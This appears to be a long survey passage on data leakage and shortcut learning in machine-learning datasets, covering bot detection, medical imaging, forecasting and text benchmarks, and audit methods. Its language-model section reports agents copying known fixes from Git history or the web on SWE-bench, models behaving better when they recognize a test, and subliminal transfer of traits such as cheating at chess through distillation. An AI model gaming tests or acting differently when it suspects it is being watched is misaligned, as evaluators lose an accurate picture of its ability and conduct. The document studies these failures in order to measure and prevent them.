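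Researchers trained small decision trees, which reach an answer in at most four questions, on 11 widely used datasets for detecting Twitter bots. On eight of the nine datasets where they could make a comparison, the tree's accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best published model's. The creators of the ninth had identified bots by the timing of their retweets, which the trees did not receive.

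In three cases, the questions that worked best reflected how researchers had collected or labeled the accounts:

| Dataset | Useful question | Accuracy of the tree | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | Has the account tweeted "earthquake"? | 0.98 | The human accounts came from a project on natural disasters |
| twibot-2020 | Is the account verified? | 0.82 | The researchers started from well-known accounts and automatically labeled verified ones human |
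| caverlee-2011 | When did the user create the account? | 0.91 | Most of the spam accounts were new when the researchers collected them |

The documentation for cresci-2017 described the dataset's human accounts as a random sample of Twitter users. Hays and colleagues looked up several of these accounts and found that each had tweeted about an earthquake, and that an automated account had then asked for more information. The dataset's creators later confirmed that the accounts came from their earlier work on disasters.

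A simple rule could also work because bots really are easy to recognize, in which case a model trained on some datasets should work on others. To test this, Hays and colleagues trained random forests on all but one of the main datasets and tested them on the one left out. For six of the ten datasets, balanced accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.50. For three others, it was between 0.77 and 0.84, but these shared accounts with the training data or came from researchers who had used similar methods.

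The forests received only four numbers per account, such as its follower and tweet counts, so richer models might transfer better. But these numbers were informative within the training datasets, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.71 to 0.83 on new accounts. Differences in the kinds of bots don't fully explain the failure to transfer either. Among accounts that researchers had bought as fake followers, a single question was enough to tell which of the two datasets an account came from with a balanced accuracy of 0.94, much as a network can identify which hospital took an X-ray.

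These errors can spread to other research because social scientists often use bot detectors to sort accounts before studying elections or misinformation. If a detector treats new accounts as bots, a study might wrongly conclude that bots spread whatever new users discuss. Gallwitz and Kreil go further in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), arguing that studies relying on Botometer, a popular detector, have investigated only "false positives and artifacts". Hays and colleagues' results are a good reason to doubt such studies, but they do not show that every flagged account is human.

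### Comparison with medicine

Many of these failures also occur in medicine. Filling in missing values in the civil-war data before separating the test cases is the same kind of mistake as oversampling the premature-birth data before the split. ISOT and the brain-tumor collections both have duplicates across their training and test sets. The war records that revealed the outcome resemble diagnosis codes that coders add after a patient leaves the hospital. In both fields, researchers were misled by reusing a faulty processed dataset, as happened with the cancer microbiome data.

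It is harder to say which field has more leakage, because reviewers chose their papers in different ways. Princeton University's running list includes a review that found problems in 156 of 171 legal papers, compared with four of 12 papers on civil wars. Even within medical research, the results range from three of 15 papers to 21 of 24.

Labeling by source causes a different problem. In medicine, label and source also coincided when researchers took their COVID-19 patients from one collection and everyone else from another. But a doctor can test each patient for the disease, so researchers can look for sick and healthy patients at the same hospital. The ISOT labels have no basis independent of the source, and the bot datasets often lack a reliable one.

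This also limits how researchers can test for the problem. Howard and colleagues could keep all of a hospital's tissue slides on one side of the split because the remaining hospitals still had patients of both kinds. In ISOT, every real article comes from Reuters, so keeping Reuters on one side would leave the other with no real articles. Verma suggests collecting true and false articles from the same publisher, for example by using reports that an outlet later corrected or retracted. A model could not tell those apart by recognizing the publisher.

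## Hidden signals in the training and testing of language models

An image classifier can use only the pixels it receives, but a language model working as an agent can also open files, run commands and search the web, so it can find signals that its testers overlooked. Such signals occur in tests of coding, forecasting and medical knowledge, and in the text that one model writes to train another.

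### Repository history in SWE-bench

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the bug and the project's code from before the fix. Its solution counts as correct if the code then passes tests that the model cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 clear ones, which became SWE-bench Verified.

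The projects use Git, a program that stores every saved version of the code. SWE-bench's test environments came with this history, and in 2025 a post on the benchmark's GitHub page revealed that the history included versions saved after the bug report. Some agents found the programmers' fix in these later versions and copied it. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) classes this as inference-time contamination, because the answer leaks from the test environment and not from the training data. The history is a storage artifact, like the patient numbers that predicted a diagnosis, but it contains the complete answer instead of a clue.

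The maintainers had thought their code already hid the later versions. They said the flaw had affected very few runs, though they had no automatic way to check old ones. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that the maintainers removed the future history from the environments and cleaned them further in early 2026. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a stricter setup that also blocks network access.

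Copies of an answer can remain elsewhere in the files. *Maco-RL* (2026) found that, during training, models retrieved fixes from Git history and copied missing code from a build folder or a second copy of the source. The researchers removed all three. A leak in training may do more lasting harm than one in a test, because the model is rewarded for finding the answer and may learn to search for answers in other tasks.

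Jain's company, Cursor, makes coding tools and measured the effect on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same kind. An automated auditor examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model since superseded, and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the known fix. The agent found the fix on the public web in 57% of all runs and in the Git history in 9%. Cursor then deleted the history, blocked nearly all web access and repeated the tests:

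| Model and benchmark | Open environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model), SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points on SWE-bench Pro, but sealing the environment lowered its score by only 14 points. The model could apparently have solved most of those problems without looking up the answer. Part of the drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation.

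The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on either benchmark. A leak in a benchmark can therefore do little harm for years until models become good enough to find it, and it then exaggerates their progress. OpenAI's models followed this pattern less clearly and generally had smaller gaps.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* gave two other reasons for abandoning the benchmark. The first was faulty tests. Of the benchmark's 500 problems, engineers reviewed 138 that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%). One test required a function to have a particular name that the problem description never mentioned.

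The second reason was contamination of the training data. For some problems, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identifier.

Each fault makes the other worse. A programmer who has never seen the fix will probably fail a test that requires an unmentioned name, while a model that has memorized the fix can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced a setting that the tests required but the description did not mention.

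Deleting the history from the test environment cannot remove an answer that a model has memorized. OpenAI's checks had found much less memorization of SWE-bench Pro, so it recommended that benchmark instead. But Cursor's agents looked up many fixes on the same benchmark, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) cites reports from 2025 and 2026 of leaks through the benchmark's repositories.

### Date-restricted search in forecasting tests

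Finding out whether a forecast was right can take months or years, so researchers often test models on questions about the past. They choose a date, such as the day a question was first posed, and let the model search only for web pages from before that date.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues warned in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that search engines do not reliably enforce date limits. Websites update pages without changing the publication date, and an old article may have a sidebar with current headlines. One search limited to January through September 2024 returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Such leaks are acquisition artifacts because they come from collecting the pages after the event.

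The ranking of search results may also leak information, even if every page is old. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the city's Institute of Virology, which became world famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic. Paleka and colleagues suspect the search engine's present-day ranking was responsible, but they could not confirm it.

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often date-filtered searches return pages containing later information. For each of 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, they retrieved about 100 pages from Google, limited to dates before the question opened. A language model judged whether each page gave away later events, and its ratings agreed reasonably well with people's on a sample of 134 pages. For 71% of the questions,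 at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. The shares for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

One question was whether another country would join NATO before 2024. The search returned a page supposedly last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland had joined in 2023. Missing information can also be a clue. If the question is whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, a timeline of their conflict that runs to 2025 without mentioning a war reveals the answer.

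El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The model scored 0.244 without any pages and 0.242 with pages that leaked nothing about the future, so those pages barely helped. With pages that contained major leaks, it scored 0.108.

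This experiment used 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer, and in the last condition the model received only pages that leaked it. An ordinary search would mix those with many harmless pages, so a typical forecasting test probably overstates a model's ability by less than these scores suggest.

Deleting the leaking pages only partly solves the problem. Before it was updated, a page may have contained evidence for the wrong answer, so removing it can make a question easier than it was for forecasters at the time. Paleka and colleagues suggest searching a stored collection of pages from the period, or using only news sites and other sources with reliable dates.

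### Clues in medical questions

Exam questions can give away their answers without any outside search. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, examined 7,706 multiple-choice questions about medical images from six collections. They gave open models different parts of each question:

| What the models received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and answer options | 62.63% |
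| Question and answer options | 53.96% |
| Image and answer options | 43.84% |
| Answer options only | 29.71% |

Much of the 53.96% is probably legitimate, since a doctor can often recognize a disease from the patient's history. But it still makes the full score a poor measure of how well a model interprets images.

Exam writers tend to make the correct option in a multiple-choice question longer and more specific than the others, which gives models a clue. When Wang and colleagues rewrote 306 questions to remove this difference, accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points. Models chose the rewritten wrong options 9.47 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.87 points less often. If the rewriting had only made the questions harder, models should have chosen the untouched wrong options more often too. Accuracy also fell by 3.50 points when the researchers removed words like "never"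 and "only" that made wrong options implausible, and by 4.77 points when they removed wording about location or direction that singled out the right option.

In 65 cases, text in the image revealed the answer or strongly narrowed the choice. The researchers could easily repair only 15 of these, too few for a useful estimate of the effect on accuracy. Arrows, circles and other marks added after the scan are much more common. These can be preprocessing artifacts, although an arrow is legitimate if the question asks what it points to. Removing such marks from 200 images lowered the accuracy of several models by three to four percentage points. Other models lost little accuracy, even though their explanations often mentioned the marks.

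Wang and colleagues also assembled 1,000 questions with fewer clues. Without the image, models answered only 5.21% of these correctly, well below the 20% expected from guessing in one of the source collections. The score is probably this low because the researchers chose questions partly by how much each one depended on its image. Even with all the information, the models scored only 26.59%. In a sample of 70 errors, the researchers attributed 29 mainly to faults in the question or its data, so questions without obvious shortcuts can still be flawed.

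### Subliminal learning

A signal in training data can change a model's behavior even when the data seem unrelated to that behavior. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported such an effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Nature* published their paper in April 2026. The effect occurs in distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's output.

In one experiment, researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any references to owls from the output and trained a student model on what remained. The student came from the same base model but never received the instruction. When asked for its favorite animal, it chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students trained on a neutral model's output, according to Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*. Other students acquired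 violent attitudes from filtered data in a similar way. The preference for owls did not transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which has a different base.

A theorem in the original work explains why a shared starting point would matter. The following calculation gives the basic idea. Let Δ be the small change to the base model's parameters that gave the teacher its trait. This change shifts the teacher's outputs on the number task by roughly JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. The student starts from the base model and takes one small training step to reduce its squared difference from the teacher's outputs. That step changes its parameters by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is proportional to the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

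Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher overall, whatever the training data are about. Suppose a model has two parameters, the trait changed them by (1, 2) in the teacher, and J is (3, −1). The teacher's output shifts by 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1, so the student's parameters move in the direction (3, −1). The second parameter moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of the two directions is still positive, at 1 × 3 + 2 × (−1) = 1. The guarantee doesn't hold for a student with other starting parameters, because it responds to the data differently.

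*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem covers only a first step near the shared starting point, whereas real training takes many steps. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tracked the whole of training in small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network had three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student was trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

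On average, 78% of the student's training steps also pointed slightly toward better digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs just as well.

### Replications and limits

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reproduced the number experiment with an open Qwen model. In one extension, the teacher favored Donald Trump. Its student named Trump in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on neutral numbers. But students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals, and another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

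The training method also matters. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found the same in three models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later produced the effect while training all the parameters. This suggests LoRA isn't strictly necessary, though their model was far smaller.

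Tang and colleagues also found that transfer does not require the teacher and student to have the same starting parameters, though sharing them helps a great deal. When both were the same small model, 97% of students developed a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting parameters and the order of their original training data, only 19% of students exceeded every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points. The strongest transfer between different models often required so much training that it damaged the student's general language ability.

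More complex traits can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student model on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student stayed at 26.6%. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a chess game it could not win fairly. A student trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. This student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, which contain more information than the numbers alone.

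### Does subliminal learning involve a non-content signal?

Subliminal learning partly fits the definition of a non-content signal, because the numbers carry information about which model produced them that is unrelated to what they represent. But a non-content signal also predicts a label, and a model uses it because doing so improves its score. The student's preference for owls does not help it continue a list of numbers, and is a side effect of imitating the teacher.

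The signal can also be hard to detect without a related model. Any good image classifier can detect a scanner's texture. But van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from neutral ones, and its AUC was only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. A more powerful classifier might do better.

In some models, though, the signal is an ordinary statistical trace. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched how often the teacher had started a list with each number. These random lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia family of models and 5% to 36% in the OLMo family. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that other researchers had found that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the effect.

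The signal in subliminal learning can be described as a trace of the model that generated the training data. It changes the model trained on that data but does not predict a label. Developers cannot rely on reading or filtering the data to find this trace, so they also need to record which model generated each example and which base model that generator was built from.

### Recognizing a test from its format

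An agent can also infer from its surroundings that it is taking a test. Jain describes a task based on a bug from 2019. The agent tried to reproduce the bug in the test environment's copy of the program, but the testers had built the environment after the bug was fixed, so the program worked normally. The agent inferred that someone had already solved the problem and began searching for the solution.

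In forecasting, knowing that a question is part of a test can be enough to answer it. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a model that knows it is being tested in 2025, on questions with known answers, can deduce that she died before then. A model could similarly deduce the answers to at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and at least 10% in another.

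Test recognition causes a different problem when a score is meant to predict how a model will behave in use. Suppose a model acts improperly in 10% of real tasks but in only 1% of those it recognizes as tests, and it recognizes 80% of tests. Its measured rate will be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. A larger test of the same kind would measure that 2.8% more precisely but get no closer to the 10% rate in use. If the next version recognizes 95% of tests, the measured rate falls to 1.45%, and the model appears to have improved even though its behavior in use is the same. Jain warns that sealing the history and the web does not prevent a model from behaving differently when it recognizes a test.

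A change in prompt format can hide a model's trait even if the model does not recognize that it is being tested. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Each training example began with Qwen's usual system prompt, a short standing instruction. When the trained model was tested with the same prompt, 50.4% of its answers mentioned wolves. Without it, only 12.9% did, compared with 8.9% for the original model. A tester who left out the system prompt would have found almost no sign of a preference that users who kept it would have seen in half the answers.

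## Tests that show whether a label can be predicted without the content

Some tests examine the dataset before anyone trains a model, and others examine the finished model. Both kinds are useful because a model can ignore a non-content signal in the dataset or exploit one that nobody has thought of.

### Content-free controls

A content-free control is a simple classifier that receives only inputs that should say nothing about the label, such as an image's width and height. If the dataset is sound, the classifier should do no better than guessing. Toufah and colleagues used controls like this to find the faults in the mammography collections. Their procedure works for most datasets:

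1. List inputs that should be uninformative, such as file dimensions, sub-collection, serial number, and simple measures of texture after resizing.
2. Choose the score at which the project will stop, and write it down before running any control.
3. Split the data so that all of a patient's records stay on the same side.
4. Train a standard classifier on each set of inputs separately, using its default settings. If researchers tune the classifier, critics can object that they tuned it until the dataset failed.
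5. If a control exceeds the limit, find out why before training the model of interest.

The controls are quick to run. Reading the dimensions of 10,229 mammography files took about four minutes, and training the classifier on a collection of about 2,000 images takes seconds.

Toufah and colleagues also tested how well age alone predicts malignancy, but they did not treat a high score as a reason to stop a study, because cancer is more common in older patients. In the Chinese database, age alone had an AUC of about 0.68. An image model has to beat that score before anyone can conclude that it uses more than the patient's apparent age.

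The researchers set their limit at an AUC of 0.60. To see how large a difference that represents, suppose that a measurement has a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in both classes. If the class averages are d standard deviations apart, then

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. An AUC of 0.60 corresponds to d = 0.36. If image widths had a standard deviation of 100 pixels, for example, suspicious images would only need to be 36 pixels wider on average to reach the limit.

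The limit therefore catches small differences but is still well above chance variation. Toufah and colleagues repeated controls on 20 random splits. Among those that scored close to 0.5, the largest standard deviation was 0.0217, so 0.60 is 4.6 standard deviations above guessing. The exact limit matters only for borderline collections. Of 24 results, 16 failed at 0.55, 14 at 0.60 and 10 at 0.70.

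Toufah and colleagues warn that a pass "is not a certificate". A control can detect only the signals its designers thought of, as the serial numbers in the Chinese database showed, and a single untuned classifier may miss some of those. A failure proves that the label is predictable from the chosen inputs, but not that an image model would exploit the same difference.

Text datasets allow similar controls. In natural language inference, a model decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it, or neither. A model that receives only the hypothesis should have to guess among the three answers. In *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, Shao (2026) found that such a model was right 59.75% of the time on SNLI, a widely used dataset. Verma describes the fake-news classifier that received only the subject field as a direct analogue of this test.

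### Masking

Researchers can also mask the part of a medical image that shows the disease and check whether a model can still make the diagnosis. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. They trained separate networks on full images, on images without the relevant region, and on images of that region alone. The outline of a blacked-out lung still shows the lung's shape, so they also covered a rectangle around the lungs.

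Even without that rectangle, a network reached an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and beam direction reached 0.60, so the rest of the image held additional information. Networks trained on full X-rays also did better when the lungs were missing than when only the lungs were visible. A radiology resident who examined 35 cases without the relevant region recognized the disease in only two.

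A good score on masked images shows that the remaining pixels predict the label, but those pixels may include real signs of disease. One of the resident's two correct answers was an enlarged heart, which is visible with the lungs covered. If a network was trained on full X-rays, a poor score on images of the lungs alone is also hard to interpret, because those images look unlike anything in its training data.

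The eye photographs gave no such warning. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and the networks seemed to depend on it as well:

| Images used for training and testing | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full photograph | 0.68 |
| Disc only, exact outline | 0.78 |
| Disc only, rectangle | 0.64 |
| Disc removed, exact outline | 0.58 |
| Disc removed, rectangle | 0.44 |

However, doctors look at the size of the cup, a hollow in the disc, relative to the disc, and disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. When Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area in only the glaucoma images, the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0. The network apparently used the larger disc size to predict glaucoma, although the enlargement also exposed some tissue around the disc. Masking cannot reveal a shortcut that lies inside the region a sound model should use.

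### Matched test sets

Case-control matching tests whether a model still works when a suspected variable no longer predicts the label. For each test patient with the disease, researchers look for a patient without it who matches on scanner, age group or another recorded trait. The Mount Sinai hip-fracture model did no better than chance when tested this way.

Suppose a hospital used scanner A for 70 of 100 patients with a fracture and 180 of 900 patients without one. A model that recognizes only scanner A would predict fractures with an AUC of 0.5 + (0.7 − 0.2)/2 = 0.75. If researchers keep all 100 fracture patients and compare them with 100 patients without a fracture, 70 from scanner A and 30 from the other scanners, that model's AUC falls to 0.5. A model that detects fractures should score about the same on both sets.

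A drop in score after matching shows that the model benefited from the matched variables or something closely related to them. A stable score rules out only those variables, and researchers can match only on what someone recorded, which is often less than they expect. In *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025) found that a header field that can show the direction of the X-ray beam did so in only 56.5% of 22,274 files. In 2.9% of those, it would have labeled a side view as a frontal one.

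Matching also requires patients from both classes with the same value. Toufah and colleagues tried to compare normal and suspicious mammograms of similar size by keeping only images below 0.5 megapixels. In their local copy, the remaining normal images had 0.48 megapixels and the suspicious (BI-RADS 4) images had 0.27, so a classifier still separated the classes perfectly. Matching also shrinks the test set, which makes the score less precise. In the scanner example, it leaves 200 of 1,000 patients.

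### Changing one artifact

The most direct way to test whether a model uses an artifact is to change only the artifact and measure how the output changes. DeGrave and colleagues did this by swapping the left-right markers on COVID-19 X-rays. They used random patches as a comparison because any edit might slightly affect a network's output.

Selby and colleagues ran a similar test on text in X-rays. They trained networks to identify the direction of the beam, which technicians sometimes write on the image. A network trained on the original images became significantly less accurate when the researchers erased the text. Networks trained on images without text did well whether or not the test images contained any.

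Image generators allow subtler edits. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used one to add a single disease to normal chest X-rays. All the diagnostic models they tested then gave higher estimates for diseases the researchers had not added. When they added a lung mass, scores for other findings rose by 20 to 58 percentile points even in Ark+, the least affected model. The shortcuts in this study are other diseases rather than traces of the pipeline, but researchers could use the same method to edit a marker or a tube.

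The edit has to change only what the researchers intend. Two radiologists judged 93% of RoentMod's images realistic. But for most conditions, they also saw an unrequested enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images, so a model that reported one in those images was right.

For text, Shao shuffles the evidence. Each question keeps its correct answer but receives another question's documents. The difference in accuracy,

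ΔEvi = accuracy with the right evidence − accuracy with shuffled evidence,

should be clearly positive if the evidence matters. On SNLI, where the premise is the evidence, a simple word-based model gave −0.010, which suggests that the premise is irrelevant. BERT, a more capable language model, gave 0.367. The simple model had been too weak to use the premise, so a null result should be repeated with a stronger model before anyone blames the dataset.

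Shuffling the evidence can also reveal a problem that a metadata control misses. Shao built an artificial dataset to show this. Metadata alone gave 64% of the full model's accuracy, which does not look alarming, but shuffling the evidence did not change the full model's accuracy. Shao found no existing benchmark with this pattern.

If changing an artifact alters the model's output, the model uses that artifact, at least in the images tested. If the output stays the same, the model may still get the same information elsewhere. In the NIH's X-rays, for example, each of many separate regions was enough to identify the hospital.

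### Probes for the source or scanner

A probe may recover the hospital or scanner from a model's embeddings, but as the compression experiments showed, a network can encode much more about a trace than it uses. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues discuss one reason in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025). If one hospital has sicker patients, an embedding that describes the disease well also carries some information about the hospital. To reduce this effect, they train separate classifiers for patients with and without the disease, so the diagnosis cannot help identify the source. If the trace is still recoverable, researchers still have to change it or match on it to show that the model relies on it.

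Probes can also miss weak traces. *ShortKit-ML* includes simulations with 1,000 records in which two groups differed by a set amount in some dimensions of an embedding. A probe missed a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in every run and found one of 0.5 in every run.

### Is external validation enough?

The standard check is to test a model on data from other hospitals, which does not require guessing the artifact in advance. Many artifacts are specific to one machine or collection, so a model that relies on them should do worse elsewhere. Sourget and colleagues trained networks on images with the rectangle around the lungs masked out. These networks did well on PadChest but had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.58 on ChestX-ray14, the NIH's collection. However, the NIH images were unmasked, so the networks faced a new kind of image as well as a new hospital.

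DeGrave and colleagues argue that some shortcuts, such as recognizing a patient's sex or the direction of the X-ray beam, can also work at new hospitals. The difference in how patients were positioned also held in both of their datasets. Suppose two hospitals each use portable scanners for 70% of COVID-19 patients and 30% of other patients. A model that recognizes only the portable view has an AUC of 0.5 + (0.7 − 0.3)/2 = 0.70 at both, so testing it at the second hospital would make it seem to generalize. At a hospital that uses portable scanners for everyone, its AUC would be 0.5.

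The objection is sound, but external validation is still worth running because it can expose a shortcut that nobody suspected. A good result shows only that the model works at hospitals like the ones tested. Testing at one hospital where the suspected association is absent or reversed is more informative than adding several that follow the same routine. A drop in performance can also come from differences in patients or labeling rules, as it may have for the pneumonia models.

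DeGrave and colleagues conclude that developers should also have to examine what their models use, and they recommend explanation methods such as saliency maps for this.

### What saliency maps can and cannot show

Saliency maps have revealed real problems. DeGrave and colleagues used them to find the left-right markers. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, coarse maps mainly highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, but more detailed maps of the same network also highlighted monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations.

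Saliency maps work best when researchers already know what to look for. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, adds a small white square to the corner of every training picture of a car and to no picture of a cat. On test pictures with the square, the peak of a simple saliency map fell on the square 96% of the time, and the peak from Grad-CAM, another common method, fell there every time. On pictures without the square, the model still relied on that corner, but the simple map's peak fell there only 56% of the time, compared with 92% for Grad-CAM. Someone who used only the simple map, and only on pictures without the square, could easily have missed the problem.

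In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three types of explanation on models trained to use an artifact. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know what the artifact was, especially if it was something like a blurred background rather than a visible object. Some explanations also pointed to an artifact that the model did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favorable conclusion for some methods. It measures whether a method gives different explanations for models with and without a shortcut. This comparison is useful for researchers, but it requires a model without the shortcut, which most developers don't have.

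People also have to interpret the maps correctly. In a user study in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. They still did not clearly reject the model that relied on the background, although they clearly rejected models with other faults.

A saliency map shows which part of an image a model relies on, but the model may rely on the right part for the wrong reason. Sourget and colleagues' maps highlighted the optic disc in a glaucoma image, but could not show whether the network compared the cup with the disc or measured only the disc. Scanner noise is even harder to show on a map because it covers the whole image. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* argues more broadly that saliency maps rarely separate the causes of a prediction from features that merely accompany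 those causes.

One response is to test each map. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) accepts a map as an explanation only if deleting the highlighted area changes the model's score more than deleting areas chosen without using the model. Its comparison areas are random patches, the center of the image and the edges of objects. DeGrave and colleagues' random patches served the same purpose. Another response is to analyze the maps for a whole dataset together, as *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) does, so that the conclusion does not depend on a few striking examples.

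### Tools that automate the audit

G-AUDIT, the method of Drenkow and colleagues, ranks every recorded attribute by two measures. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the label, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. Detectability is how well a network can recover the attribute from the data. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both are high. These are some of the results for ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions labeled as malignant or benign:

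| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The network could recover each image's original height and width even though the researchers had resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels. These dimensions probably indicate the camera or clinic. Age predicts the diagnosis almost as well as the dimensions do, but it is hard to recover from the image. Skin color is easier to recover than age but does not help predict the diagnosis.

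Drenkow and colleagues tested how much a utility as low as 0.05 could affect a model. They planted an obvious mark with that utility in the training images, then tested the model on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since real attributes are harder to detect and seldom reverse completely.

*Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier version of the method, which reliably found nearly imperceptible planted artifacts in tests with hundreds of trained models. But G-AUDIT can rank only recorded attributes, and an expert still has to decide whether a high-ranking attribute is an artifact or a legitimate sign of disease.

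ShortKit-ML combines more than 20 methods for detecting traces in embeddings. One method isn't enough, because in its tests three of them reported a trace every time in random data that contained none. Requiring at least seven of 12 methods to agree eliminated the false alarms. This rule caught stronger simulated traces but missed the weakest, which only five methods flagged.

The tool's results for real X-rays are less clear. Its developers report that probes detected patients' sex but missed race, which other methods found. However, the methods that flagged most often include the three that always raise an alarm. A fourth, based on frequencies, did the same on random 512-dimensional data, and at least one of the X-ray models produced 768-dimensional embeddings. The evidence that the probes overlooked race is therefore weak.

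*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) tested its tool on recordings with five planted correlations, four of which the classifiers learned as shortcuts. The tool clearly identified three of these four shortcuts but described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms.

Leakage between training and test data is often visible in the code. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) presents a program that analyzes notebooks, a common format for data-analysis code, and traces how data move through them without running them. One example uses 200 records of random numbers, for which the true accuracy is about 0.5. Choosing the 25 most predictive of 10,000 inputs before splitting the records raises the measured accuracy to 0.76. The program detects that the selection step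 used information from both training and test records.

The leakage detector looks for three mistakes: test records that also appear in the training data, preprocessing that uses the training and test data together, and repeated use of one test set to choose between models. The researchers checked 100 notebooks by hand. In those the detector could analyze, it found 40 of 59 problems and raised one false alarm. It reported leakage in 29.6% of 107,603 public notebooks. The true share may be higher, since 40 of the 100 hand-checked notebooks had a leak. Many of these leaks probably do little harm, because fixing them in a few notebooks often barely changed the accuracy.

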